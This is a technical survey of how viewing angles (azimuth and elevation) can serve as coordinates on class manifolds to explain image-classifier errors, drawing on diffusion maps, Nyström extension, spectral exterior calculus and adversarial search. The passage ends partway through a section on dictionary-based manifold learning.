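# Explaining image-classifier errors by viewing angle: azimuth and elevation as coordinates on a class manifold

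## Class manifolds, viewing angles and what is to be explained

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "teapot" or "pickup truck". Most classifiers are neural networks, and people cannot tell from a network's internal numbers why it labels one picture correctly and a very similar one incorrectly. Explanation by viewing angle is an attempt to account for mistakes with a frequent cause, the direction from which the camera views the object. Pictures of one object from all directions form a smooth surface inside the much larger space of all possible pictures, and two angles can serve as coordinates on that surface, roughly as longitude and latitude do on a globe.

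Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rendered a computer model of a teapot from all around and passed the pictures to InceptionV3, a widely used network at the time. The network's score for "teapot" was 100% from one direction but dropped to almost 0% after the camera moved slightly around the pot. People in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

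We can write this error as a change in pixels. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, so the error is the list of differences between the correctly labelled picture and the mislabelled one. This list is exact, but nobody can interpret it, and it applies only to that pair of pictures. Adding the same differences to a picture of the teapot from behind produces a smudge.

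The other way is to describe a slight change in the camera's compass direction, with the teapot and the light kept the same. This description takes only one number. An engineer can use it to place a camera at that angle, check whether the neighbouring angles fail too, try a second teapot, or look for gaps in the training photographs on that side. The description is also a claim about a range of pictures nobody has taken yet, so it can turn out to be false.

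### Classifier, loss and error map

An image x is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A classifier C assigns x a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and the scores add up to 1. The predicted label is the one with the highest score. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's score, which is 0 when that score is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A decision boundary is the set of images at which two labels tie for the highest score, so the predicted label changes from one side of the boundary to the other.

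Many factors change a picture without changing its correct label. Turning a teapot or moving the lamp, for example, changes nearly every pixel, but the picture still shows a teapot. These are called nuisance factors, and the two that matter here are azimuth and elevation. Azimuth is the compass direction from which the camera views the object, from 0 to 360 degrees. Elevation is the camera's angle above the horizontal plane through the object, from 0 degrees for a level view to 90 degrees for a view from directly above. A camera pointed at the object's centre from distance r, with azimuth a and elevation e, is at position (r cos e cos a, r cos e sin a, r sin e).

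Azimuth and elevation leave out roll (a tilt of the camera about its own line of sight), distance, and any shift of the object away from the middle of the frame. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, to search for poses in which networks misclassified school buses and fire trucks.

Hamdi and Ghanem's set-up fits on one line:

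f(u) = C(R(S, u))

Here S is a three-dimensional shape, u = (a, e) is the pair of angles, and R is a renderer, a program that computes the picture a camera at u would take of S. C now stands for only the score for the shape's true label. Everything except u stays fixed, so f is a function of the two angles and takes values between 0 and 1.

An error map shows f evaluated on a grid of angles, with each cell coloured by the score, the loss or the predicted label. A patch of wrong labels is a set of angles at which the classifier fails, and its edge is where the decision boundary cuts through the surface formed by the object's pictures. The statement "the classifier mislabels this pickup above 35 degrees of elevation" describes the shape of such a patch.

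With two angles, the map needs only 16,200 pictures, at one-degree steps over 360 azimuths and 45 elevations. But as Hamdi and Ghanem point out, the number of pictures grows as N to the power n for n factors with N values each. Adding a hundred lamp positions would already raise 16,200 to 1.62 million. A more basic obstacle is that the map requires the shape S and control of the camera. Someone who has only photographs has neither, and must recover the angles from the photographs themselves. If this is possible, it is because of how the pictures lie in image space.

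### Why two angles give a surface, and a full turn a band

Fix the shape and let u vary. Each u gives one picture, that is, one point in image space. Move the azimuth a little and the point shifts in one direction; move the elevation a little and it shifts in another. To first order,

R(S, u + du) ≈ R(S, u) + (∂R/∂a) da + (∂R/∂e) de

Each of the two derivatives lists how fast every pixel brightens or darkens per degree. These two lists span the tangent space, the plane of directions in which one can move from the point and stay on the surface to first order. The surface is two-dimensional because there are two such lists, however many pixels the image has. The slope of f in azimuth is the inner product of ∂R/∂a with the gradient of the classifier's score, so it reflects only the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel changes that a sideways camera move produces.

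The argument requires that different angles give different pictures and that the pictures change gradually with angle. A plain round vase fails the first condition because it looks the same from every azimuth, so its images form a curve instead of a surface. On the second condition, Murase and Nayar (1995) caution in *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance* that even a small turn of a very shiny or finely textured object can change the brightness dramatically.

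A class manifold is the smooth, low-dimensional surface on which the images of one class are assumed to lie within the space of all images. Pictures of a single rigid model under fixed light more or less form a two-dimensional surface, because only azimuth and elevation vary between them. Across all pickups, differences in paint, body shape, load and weather each add dimensions. The claim that these images still form a smooth surface of modest dimension is a hypothesis, and it has more support in some settings than in others.

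Plotted with azimuth on the horizontal axis and elevation on the vertical axis, the viewing angles fill a rectangle. At every elevation, the image at 360 degrees is the same as the image at 0 degrees, so the rectangle's left and right edges represent the same images. Joining these edges gives the surface the shape of a band, like a napkin ring. Level and steep views give different images, so the bottom and top edges stay separate and form the band's two rims.

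A single number cannot describe position all the way around a ring without a jump somewhere, like the jump from 359 back to 0. Alcorn and colleagues avoided the jump by storing each rotation angle as its cosine and sine. A method that recovers azimuth from images must likewise either use two numbers for the angle or cut the band open.

### The word "intrinsic"

The numbers that fix a point on a class manifold are its intrinsic parameters. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023), a study of simulated vehicles, uses the term for azimuth and for elevation, which it calls the down look angle. In camera geometry, however, azimuth and elevation are extrinsic parameters, because they describe where the camera is and which way it points. Intrinsic parameters there are properties of the camera that stay the same when it moves, such as focal length, pixel size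 and the centre of the image.

Both usages are correct because they describe different things. In the geometry of surfaces, "intrinsic" describes what one could measure without leaving the surface, as an ant on a globe could measure distances along the ground. The two angles are external to the camera's optics but internal to the surface of images. Murase and Nayar use the term differently again, calling shape and reflectance intrinsic because they are constant for a rigid object, while pose varies from scene to scene.

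### From turntables to unsorted faces

Murase and Nayar were the first of the researchers discussed here to build and use such a surface. They put an object on a motorised turntable and photographed it at 90 positions, four degrees apart, under each of five directions of light, for 450 pictures per object. After scaling every picture to the same size and brightness, they compressed the set with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the pictures vary most. Fewer than 20 dimensions were enough for the objects they tried. Each picture became a point in this smaller space, and they fitted a smooth surface g(θ₁, θ₂) through the points, with θ₁ for the turntable's rotation and θ₂ for the direction of light. When they held the light constant, the surface reduced to a curve, which was closed because the turntable made a full turn.

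To estimate the pose in a new picture, they placed the picture in the same small space as a point z and looked for the angles that minimise the distance ‖z − g(θ₁, θ₂)‖. On 1,080 test pictures of four similar-looking objects, at poses in between those of the learning set, the average error was half a degree with 90 learning poses and one degree with 18. These are good results, but they come from a laboratory with a cleanly separated object and controlled light. They also knew the angle of every learning picture beforehand from the turntable, so the coordinates on their surface were already labelled.

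Isomap, a method for finding low-dimensional structure in data, works without that help. It takes unordered pictures and links those that are close to each other pixel by pixel. It then estimates the distance between remote pictures by adding up short distances along the links, and lays all the points out on a flat map that preserves those estimates as well as possible. Tenenbaum's *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations* applied an early version to 10,000 small renderings of one head. The map's two axes correlated with azimuth at 0.99 and with elevation at 0.95. Principal component analysis and the other global methods he tried gave nothing interpretable on the same pictures. The better-known version of 2000 added a moving light. From 698 face images, it returned three coordinates, which correlated at 0.99 with left-right pose, 0.90 with up-down pose and 0.92 with the direction of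 the light.

The faces were an easy case in one respect. Tenenbaum's camera moved only from one profile to the other and ten degrees up or down, so his pictures formed an open strip. A full turn would close the strip into a ring, and Isomap's guarantee covers only surfaces without holes or intrinsic curvature. Tenenbaum gives the complete view space of an object as an example of what the method could not yet handle. Isomap also produced two unlabelled axes, which Tenenbaum could name "azimuth" and "elevation" because he had generated the pictures and could compare the axes with the angles he had used.

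### Errors as small changes of pixels

None of this early work was about mistakes. The standard way of hunting for a classifier's mistakes came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones that a network nevertheless gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the search in a general form: among all the changes δ in an allowed set, find the one that makes the loss at x + δ largest. The allowed set is usually a small ball around the image, within which no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε. Projected gradient descent looks for the worst point in this ball by repeating two moves:

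xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The gradient ∇L indicates, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The first step changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The second step, Π, keeps the image within the ball by clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Despite being called gradient descent, the procedure increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. The search is dependable. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

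However, the search gives the first kind of description of an error, a long list of pixel changes with no name. The ball also excludes most changes of camera. When an object turns even slightly, pixels along its outline switch from background to object at full strength, so the largest change at a single pixel is usually far greater than ε. A network that resists every attack inside the ball may therefore still fail when the camera moves. Mądry and colleagues call richer notions of similarity between images an important direction for future research. Mahler and colleagues keep the step along the gradient but then return to the class manifold instead of the ball.

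### What an explanation by angle must deliver

The first requirement is a coordinate, a number computable from the image that varies smoothly over the class manifold. Murase and Nayar used the rotation angle of a turntable, while Isomap and, later, diffusion maps compute coordinates from distances between images.

Someone then has to show that the coordinate is azimuth, and not azimuth mixed with the direction of the light or azimuth on an uneven scale. A correlation of 0.99 with known angles is strong evidence of this, but only someone who knows the angles can compute it.

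Finally, the explanation has to be true of the classifier. Suppose a search ends at a misclassified image of a pickup, and the recovered coordinates put it at an elevation of 38 degrees. Even if the coordinate is accurate and correctly named as elevation, the claim that the classifier fails above 35 degrees may be wrong, because it may misclassify the truck at those elevations from only one azimuth.

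## How the geometry of a class manifold is estimated from images

Mahler and colleagues start with only the pixel distances between pairs of pictures, as Isomap does. They use these distances to compute smooth functions on the class manifold, evaluate those functions at new pictures, move pictures onto the manifold, and find its tangent directions.

Each step has a counterpart on the unit circle, where we can check the answer by hand. Suppose we have N points on the circle, in no particular order, and don't know their angles. The images from a full turn of the camera form a similar loop, which differs mainly in that it bends through thousands of dimensions.

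### From distances to smooth functions

The first step turns distances into similarities:

K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2ε²)

The entry K_ij is close to 1 when pictures i and j nearly coincide and close to 0 when they lie more than a few ε apart, where ε is the bandwidth. With ε = 0.5 on the circle, two points 10 degrees apart have similarity 0.94 and two opposite points have similarity 0.0003. The kernel matrix K therefore describes a graph in which only near neighbours have non-negligible links. This suits images, because the pixel distance between two very different views is a poor measure of how far the camera moved.

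Let D be the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of row i of K. The graph Laplacian is L = D − K. Applied to a list f of one number per picture, it gives

(Lf)_i = Σ_j K_ij (f_i − f_j)

which is how much f at picture i differs from f at the pictures similar to it. An eigenvector of L is a list φ that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change as little as possible between similar pictures. The very smallest eigenvalue, 0, belongs to the constant list, which does not distinguish any picture from any other. The next ones vary slowly over the whole data set, and these serve as coordinates.

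On an evenly sampled circle, the first two eigenvectors after the constant one are cos θ and sin θ, followed by cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. Two numbers are needed because a single number cannot label every point on a ring uniquely without a jump. The two-argument arctangent of the first pair gives the unknown angle θ. These two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, so the computed angle may have a different starting point or run in the opposite direction. Matching it to a compass direction therefore requires extra information.

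Belkin and Niyogi named this procedure Laplacian eigenmaps in 2003 and supplied the first rigorous link to geometry. As N grows and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the graph Laplacian, properly scaled, converges to the manifold's Laplace–Beltrami operator Δ. This operator extends the ordinary second derivative to curved surfaces, with a minus sign in the convention used here. On the circle, Δf = −f″, so cos mθ and sin mθ are eigenfunctions with eigenvalue m².

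Dividing each row of K by its sum gives a matrix P = D⁻¹K. Multiplying f by P replaces each value of f with a weighted average over similar pictures. On the evenly sampled circle, P has the same eigenvectors as L, with eigenvalues λ just below 1 for smooth functions, and 2(1 − λ)/ε² approximates the eigenvalue of Δ. For dense sampling and ε = 0.5, the first three values of λ are 0.864, 0.568 and 0.295, which give estimates of 1.09, 3.45 and 5.64. The true values are 1, 4 and 9. With ε = 0.1, the first estimate becomes 1.003 and the third 8.84. A wide bandwidth therefore causes much larger errors for fast functions than for slow ones, but a small ε works only if there are enough pictures for every point to have some neighbours within that range.

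The slow functions also form a basis. Any function on the pictures, such as an angle, the classifier's score or the brightness of one pixel, is a sum

f = Σ_ℓ f̂_ℓ φ_ℓ

where the coefficient f̂_ℓ is the inner product of f with the eigenfunction φ_ℓ. On the circle this is the ordinary Fourier series, and on other manifolds it plays the same role. Keeping only the first terms smooths f, just as removing the high frequencies smooths a sound.

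### Correcting for unevenly spread pictures

Belkin and Niyogi's theorem assumes uniform sampling, meaning that equal areas of the manifold receive equal numbers of pictures on average. Even turntable photographs taken at equal camera steps violate this assumption, because the picture changes faster at some angles than at others, and the samples crowd together in image space where it changes slowly. Everyday photographs are far more uneven.

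The damage is easy to state. If q is the sampling density, the row-normalised Laplacian converges to

Δf − 2 ∇(log q) · ∇f

instead of Δf. The extra term depends on how the density changes from place to place, and on a circle with more points on one side the eigenfunctions are no longer the cosine and sine of θ. They mix the shape of the data with the habits of the person who collected it.

Diffusion maps, which Coifman and Lafon published in 2006, remove the extra term. The row sum D_ii already estimates the density around picture i, because a picture in a crowded region has many close neighbours. The method divides every similarity by the density at both ends,

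K̂ = D⁻¹ K D⁻¹

and then computes new row sums and a new Laplacian from K̂. If one half of the circle holds twice as many points, each of them now counts half as much, and the limit is Δ again. Mahler and colleagues stress that this theorem covers any smooth sampling density and a whole family of kernels that decay exponentially with distance.

A practical difficulty remains after the correction, because ε is still one number for the whole data set. Berry and Sauer (2016), in *Consistent Manifold Representation for Topological Data Analysis*, illustrate it with points in three separate boxes, two densely filled and one sparsely. Linking all points within a fixed radius cannot recover the three boxes, because any radius large enough to connect the points in the sparse box also joins the two dense ones. Linking each point to its nearest neighbour leaves every box in pieces, and linking it to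 its two nearest already connects the sparse box to a dense one.

The conformally invariant diffusion map, or CIDM, measures distance in units of the local spacing:

δ(x, y) = d(x, y) / √( s(x) s(y) )

Here d is the pixel distance and s(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among the given pictures. Mahler and colleagues often average the distances to the first k neighbours instead, so that a single odd picture affects s less. The kernel is a decreasing function of δ²/ε². It picks out fine detail in crowded regions, where s is small, and still gives weight to neighbours in sparse regions, where s is large. On the three boxes, Berry and Sauer used the distance δ with k = 10 and a cut-off instead of a smooth kernel, and found exactly three connected groups.

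They also justified the choice of s with a proof. Suppose a graph links x and y when d(x, y) is less than a constant times √(ρ(x)ρ(y)), where ρ is a local scale. On a compact m-dimensional manifold, the plain graph Laplacian converges to a Laplace–Beltrami operator only if ρ is proportional to q^(−1/m). The distance to the k-th neighbour has this property, and computing it doesn't require knowing m. A small ball of radius s contains a number of samples proportional to q·s^m, so fixing that number at k makes s proportional to q^(−1/m).

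However, the limiting operator is that of a rescaled manifold, on which the volume of a region equals the share of the samples that fell into it. On the circle, CIDM returns the cosine and sine of an angle that advances in proportion to the number of points passed. If the front half of the circle holds two thirds of the points, it takes up 240 of the 360 recovered degrees. This helps an explanation by angle when a camera goes round an object in equal steps at constant elevation, because each degree then holds the same number of pictures and the recovered angle advances evenly with azimuth, even where the picture hardly changes. With holiday photographs of cars, mostly taken from the front quarter, the rescaling works against the explanation by stretching the front and compressing the back.

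### Giving a new picture its coordinates

An eigenvector has one entry per picture in the data set and no value anywhere else. To place a new picture, or a picture that an attack has altered, the function has to be defined over the whole of image space. The Nyström extension does this by turning the eigenvector equation into a definition. Since Pφ = λφ at the given pictures, set

φ(x) = (1/λ) Σ_j k̂(x, x_j) φ(x_j)

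for any x, where k̂(x, x_j) is the similarity between x and x_j divided by the sum of the similarities between x and all the given pictures. The new value is a weighted average over the known pictures that resemble x, scaled up by 1/λ to undo the shrinkage that averaging causes. At a picture already in the set the formula returns the original value exactly. Because any function is a sum of eigenfunctions, this also extends any function.

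Sule and Czaja (2025) derive the same average differently in *Neumann eigenmaps for landmark embedding*. They require the weighted differences between a new point's value and its neighbours' values to add up to zero, a discrete version of the condition that nothing flows across a boundary. The solution is a constant multiple of the Nyström extension.

On the circle the calculation is short. Take a point at radius r and angle θ, not necessarily on the circle. Its squared distance to the circle point at angle t is r² + 1 − 2r cos(θ − t). Row normalisation cancels the part r² + 1, which is the same for every t. With ε = 0.5 the remaining weight is proportional to exp(4r cos(θ − t)). The weighted average of cos t under these weights is A(4r) cos θ, where A(κ) = I₁(κ)/I₀(κ) is a ratio of two standard functions, the modified Bessel functions. For a point on the circle itself, A(4) = 0.8635, and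 this is the eigenvalue λ. Hence

φ₁(x) = [A(4r)/A(4)] cos θ

and the same holds with sin θ for φ₂. Both values carry the same factor, so their ratio is unaffected, and the arctangent returns θ at any radius greater than zero. The extension has assigned to an off-circle point the angle of the circle point nearest to it.

### Moving a picture onto the manifold

Mahler and colleagues noticed that one can apply the extension to the pixel values themselves. Each pixel's brightness is a function on the data set, with one value per picture, so it has coefficients in the basis of eigenfunctions. Collect the coefficients of all pixels for eigenfunction ℓ into a vector x̂_ℓ, which has the format of a picture. The Nyström projection of x is then

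π(x) = Σ_{ℓ≤M} φ_ℓ(x) x̂_ℓ

It first reduces the input x to M numbers, the values of the extended eigenfunctions at x, and then sums M fixed images weighted by those numbers. The first step is non-linear, and the second is a matrix multiplication.

For the circle the "pixels" are the two plane coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, and these are the first two eigenfunctions. The projection therefore keeps the direction of a point and changes its radius from r to A(4r)/A(4). A point at radius 2 goes to A(8)/A(4) = 0.9352/0.8635 = 1.083. Applying the formula again gives A(4.332)/A(4) = 1.0135. Results for three starting radii, by the same formula, are:

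| Starting radius | After one projection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.956 | 0.992 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.014 | 1.002 |
| 10 | 1.143 | 1.022 | 1.004 |

Close to the circle, each application of the projection leaves a little under a fifth of the remaining gap. A single projection is therefore a good approximation to the nearest point, and repeating it takes little computation. The exception is the centre, where all weights are equal, the averages of cosine and sine are zero, and the projection leaves the point where it is. Every point on the circle is equally near the centre, so the centre has no unique nearest point. Mahler and colleagues point out that such points make up a negligible share of the space, and that the projection gives a blurred result near them.

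The table doesn't show that the fixed-bandwidth kernel fails numerically far from the circle. At radius 21, the largest similarity to any circle point is exp(−800), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, so the normalised weights become zero divided by zero. Under the CIDM distance, s(x) grows as x moves away, and δ² grows roughly in proportion to the distance instead of its square. This agrees with a comparison by Mahler and colleagues on noisy points around a circle. Near the data, a two-layer neural network, diffusion maps and CIDM all learned a smooth function about equally well. Far from the data, the network behaved unpredictably and the standard diffusion-map kernel had problems, while CIDM still gave a smooth extension.

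The number of eigenfunctions included, M, controls how closely the projection follows the data. If all of them are included, the projection maps each training image to itself, including its noise. Mahler and colleagues trained on noisy points using only the first 20 eigenfunctions and obtained a smooth circle through the middle of the scatter.

The extension has been observed to take the value at the nearest point of the manifold, but this has not been proved. On the ideal circle, symmetry makes the direction correct, but a manifold of truck pictures has no such symmetry. Mahler and colleagues base their claim on plots of the kind just described and call the behaviour away from the manifold an open area of research. Their attack on a classifier also depends on the projection, so an error here would directly affect the attack's reported angles.

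### Tangent directions and noise

An attack that must stay on the manifold also needs the tangent space at each picture. The usual method, local principal component analysis, estimates it from the picture's k nearest neighbours. The difficulty is choosing k. Suppose the circle points carry radial noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An arc reaching an angle α to either side has a variance of about α²/3 along the circle, so the method finds the true tangent rather than the noise direction only once α exceeds about 0.17 radians, or 10 degrees. Larger neighbourhoods solve this but introduce error from the manifold's curvature. Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* that the best size depends on the curvature and the noise level, which are usually unknown.

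The spectral exterior calculus, or SEC, builds tangent directions from the eigenfunctions instead. Berry and Giannakis (2018), in *Spectral exterior calculus*, start from an identity for the inner product of two gradients:

∇φ_i · ∇φ_j = ½ Σ_k (μ_i + μ_j − μ_k) c_ijk φ_k

Here μ_i is the eigenvalue of φ_i under Δ, and c_ijk is the coefficient of φ_k in the expansion of φ_iφ_j. The formula lets us calculate the left side, which involves slopes along the manifold, using only quantities already computed from the graph Laplacian. We can check the formula on the circle with φ_i = φ_j = cos θ. The product is cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, and the eigenvalues are 1 for cos θ, 0 for the constant and 4 for cos 2θ. The formula gives ½(2 − 0)·½ + ½(2 − 4)·½ cos 2θ = ½ − ½ cos 2θ, which is sin² θ, the square of the slope of cos θ.

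Inner products of gradients determine all lengths and angles on the manifold, so the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions contain its whole geometry. Gradients alone do not make up every vector field, though. The field that moves every circle point forward at constant speed is not the gradient of anything, because such a function would have to keep rising all the way round and still return to its starting value. Berry and Giannakis therefore use products φ_i∇φ_j. Two of them are enough here:

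cos θ ∇(sin θ) − sin θ ∇(cos θ)

has speed cos² θ + sin² θ = 1 everywhere. Combinations of this antisymmetric form also gave them somewhat better numerical results in general.

To choose among the many fields one can write this way, SEC ranks them by Dirichlet energy,

E(v) = ∫ |curl v|² + (div v)²

relative to their total squared length. The energy is high for fields that swirl, spread out or bunch up over short distances. On the circle there is no curl, and a field of speed g(θ) has energy equal to the integral of g′². Constant speed has energy 0 and comes first. Speed cos θ has relative energy 1 and speed cos 3θ has 9. In the computation, the energies and the inner products of all the products φ_i∇φ_j fill two matrices, and the ranked fields are the solutions of an eigenvalue problem involving both. Many combinations of the products describe the same field, so the procedure first discards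 the redundant ones.

Noise in one region does less harm because the ranking applies to the whole manifold. A field that followed the scatter of points in that region would have to turn sharply, which would raise its energy. Mahler and colleagues plotted both methods on a circle with uneven density and noise. Local principal component analysis, with 20, 40 or 60 neighbours, recovered the tangent in the clean stretches but not in the noisy one, and it did worse when they placed the same circle in four dimensions. The first SEC field ran smoothly around the circle in both cases. They report no error figures for this comparison.

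Kohli and colleagues analyze the noise more fully for a related method, which takes tangent directions from the gradients of the slow eigenfunctions without the SEC ranking. They treat noisy data as filling a thin tube around the manifold. For the circle, the tube is a ring, say from radius 0.9 to 1.1. The slowest function that varies across a ring of width 0.2 has an eigenvalue of about (π/0.2)² = 247. Functions that vary only around the ring have eigenvalues near m², so cos 15θ, at 225, comes before it. The first 31 eigenfunctions therefore hardly vary in the noise direction. In a thinner tube, the functions that vary across the tube come later in the list. Kohli and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for tubes around general manifolds. They also prove that the noisy graph Laplacian approaches the clean one as samples accumulate, but only if the noise shrinks at the same time.

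Their test on images is close to the subject of this report because two angles generate the data. The pictures show two puppets that rotate independently. The researchers added noise, reduced the pictures to ten dimensions, estimated two-dimensional tangent spaces and pieced these together into a flat map. The map was uninterpretable when they estimated the tangent spaces with local principal component analysis, but eigenfunction gradients produced a clear rectangle whose opposite edges matched, as they should for two full turns.

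In the same paper, using only the first 10 or 20 eigenfunctions gave poor tangents on a long, narrow strip rolled into a spiral, because these functions all varied along the strip and none varied across it. Elevation can be missed in the same way, since a band of views is also long and narrow. If a band covers 360 degrees of azimuth and 45 of elevation, and a degree of either changes the picture equally, the slowest function of elevation completes half a wave in 45 degrees. It then has the same eigenvalue as cos 4a and sin 4a, where a is azimuth, and six functions of azimuth alone come before it. A plot of the first three coordinates of such a band may therefore show no trace of elevation.

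SEC itself has two further limits. Its fields are perpendicular to one another only on average over the manifold, so at a particular image the first two may be nearly parallel and fail to span the tangent plane. Berry and Giannakis also prove convergence for closed manifolds, which have no boundary, but a band of views has two edges, and a patch cut out of it has edges on all sides.

### Sharp edges and the missing tangent

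All of this assumes that a tangent exists. Donoho and Grimes objected that for idealised pictures it does not, and Wakin and colleagues developed the point in 2005. Suppose a white object with a perfectly sharp outline sits on a black background, and a piece of the outline of length b shifts sideways by a small amount h. The two pictures then differ by full brightness on a strip of area bh, so the distance between them is √(bh). Dividing by h gives √(b/h), which grows without limit as h shrinks. The picture is therefore not differentiable with respect to camera angle at any angle.

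The objection no longer holds if the image is smoothed. If the outline fades from white to black over a width w, a shift by a small h changes the brightness by about h/w on a strip of area bw. The distance is then h√(b/w), which is proportional to h, so the derivative exists. Real pictures always have some blur, since lenses are imperfect and each sensor element collects light over a small area. A renderer that averages over each pixel also blurs the outline, but one that tests only the pixel's centre makes the brightness jump when the outline crosses that point.

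The repaired tangent is accurate only over a short range. Once an edge has moved by more than its blur width w, its derivative is non-zero in entirely different pixels, so its contribution to the new tangent is perpendicular to its contribution to the old one. Neighbouring pictures must therefore be close enough that edges move by less than w between them. For a vehicle 100 pixels long, one degree of azimuth moves the outline by at most 50 × π/180, or about 0.9 pixels, so one-degree sampling is just about fine enough without additional blurring, and ten-degree sampling is far too coarse. Heavier blurring permits wider spacing, but the tangent then describes the blurred pictures rather than the sharp ones the classifier receives.

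The coordinates depend less on smoothness than the tangents do. When a sharp picture is rotated in its own plane, the distance between two rotated copies depends only on the angle between them, so the kernel matrix still has cosines and sines as eigenvectors, whether or not a derivative exists. More generally, Berry and Giannakis cite a theorem that graph Laplacians converge spectrally on compact sets that need not be manifolds, although the limit is then not a Laplace–Beltrami operator. They also ran SEC on the Lorenz attractor, a fractal set from a simple weather model, with results they call promising, but for SEC this is numerical evidence from one example.

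### How many pictures

The convergence theorems concern infinitely many pictures, and the practical issue is how quickly the error falls. Berry and Sauer distinguish two kinds of error. Pointwise error concerns the result of applying the Laplacian to a known function at one point. Spectral error concerns eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and is the relevant kind here. With the best bandwidth for each, pointwise error falls as N^(−2/(m+6)) and spectral error as N^(−4/(m+6)), where m is the dimension of the manifold, that is, the number of factors that vary. (A curve, with m = 1, follows a separate rule for spectral error.) The spectral rate translates into the following growth in the number of pictures:

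| Factors m | Spectral error falls as | Pictures needed to halve it | Pictures needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 100 times |
| 3 | N^(−4/9) | 4.8 times | 180 times |
| 6 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |

Two viewing angles are thus an easy case. Adding the height and direction of the sun, the paint colour and the length of the vehicle makes six coordinates. The table understates the difficulty because it compares errors only within one value of m, and the starting number also rises with m, much as it does for an error map. Estimating the manifold from samples removes the need to know the angles, but it still requires dense coverage.

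The best bandwidth ε also differs between the two kinds of error. It should shrink as N^(−2/(m+6)) for spectral estimates, but only as N^(−1/(m+6)) for pointwise estimates. For 16,200 pictures and m = 2, these expressions are 0.09 and 0.30, so a bandwidth chosen by the older pointwise rule could be several times too wide for computing coordinates. Both expressions leave out constants that depend on the unknown shape of the manifold, so users tune the bandwidth on the data.

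The estimate depends on where the images lie on the manifold as well as on how many there are. Sule and Czaja collected 10,000 configurations from a simulation of the molecule butane, whose 42 atomic coordinates depend mainly on one angle of twist. The first eigenfunction of a diffusion map on these data tracked the angle. After they set aside about a tenth of the points, chosen either from the molecule's stable states or to cover the space evenly, the eigenfunction matched the angle much less closely, although about 9,000 points remained.

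## When a recovered coordinate can be called azimuth or elevation

The eigenfunctions of a class manifold are ordered from slowest to fastest varying, but this order doesn't identify the physical variable each one describes. If the images form a ring, the first two eigenfunctions give an angle, which could describe a camera circling a pickup truck or a lamp circling it. Researchers have tied such coordinates to the camera by supplying the viewing angles of the training images, by providing a list of candidate functions, or by training networks on images paired with poses.

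### Extending known angles

Mahler and colleagues use azimuth and down-look angle as labels on the manifold and describe a misclassified picture by the values of those labels. When a renderer has produced the training pictures, the elevation of each one is on record. We can expand these values in the eigenfunctions, with coefficients ê_ℓ, and use the Nyström extension to evaluate the sum at a new picture x:

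e(x) = Σ_{ℓ≤M} ê_ℓ φ_ℓ(x)

A coordinate gets the name azimuth or elevation from the recorded angles, and the geometry only extends that name to the points between them. Someone with ordinary photographs could measure the viewing angles of a few hundred and fit the coefficients by least squares, which requires at least M labelled photographs.

The choice of M affects the answer. Take the earlier band of views from 0 to 45 degrees of elevation, evenly sampled and with a degree of either angle changing the picture equally. Its eigenfunctions of elevation alone are cosines, and elevation itself is the sum

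e = 22.5 − 18.24 [ cos(πe/45) + (1/9) cos(3πe/45) + (1/25) cos(5πe/45) + … ]

With only the first cosine, the formula gives 36.5 degrees for a picture taken at 35 degrees and 4.3 for a level view. Adding the second cosine improves these to 35.5 and 2.2, but 63 other eigenfunctions come before it, most of them involving azimuth. If M is too small to include even the first cosine, every picture gets an elevation of 22.5 degrees. The errors are largest at the two rims, where the formula gives values too close to the middle of the range.

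### Choosing from a dictionary of functions

Zhang, Koelle and Meilă (2023), in *Dictionary-based Manifold Learning*, do without a recorded value for each picture. The user supplies a dictionary of functions that mean something in the field, and their algorithm, TSLasso, selects those that can serve as coordinates on the manifold. It builds on an earlier method that Meila, Koelle and Zhang (2018), in *A regression approach for explaining manifold embedding coordinates*, based on the chain rule. If a coordinate f is some unknown function h of g₁, …, g_s, then at every point

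∇f = (∂h/∂g₁) ∇g₁ + … + (∂h/∂g_s) ∇g_s

The gradient of f is a linear combination of the other gradients, however complicated h is. We can therefore find the functions that matter by fitting a linear regression at each data point and requiring all the regressions to use the same few functions.

TSLasso first estimates the tangent space at each point with local principal component analysis. It then projects the gradient of every dictionary function onto that space. For a manifold of dimension d and a dictionary of p functions, the projected gradients at point i form a matrix X_i with d rows and p columns. The algorithm looks for coefficients B that minimise

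½ Σ_i ‖I − X_i B_i‖² + (λ/√(dn)) Σ_j ‖B_j‖

where n is the number of points, I is the d-by-d identity matrix, B_i holds the coefficients at point i, and B_j collects the coefficients of function j over all points. The first term is small when the selected gradients can reproduce every tangent direction. The second, a group lasso penalty, charges for each function in use and pushes the coefficients of superfluous functions to exactly zero everywhere. The weight λ rises until only d functions remain.

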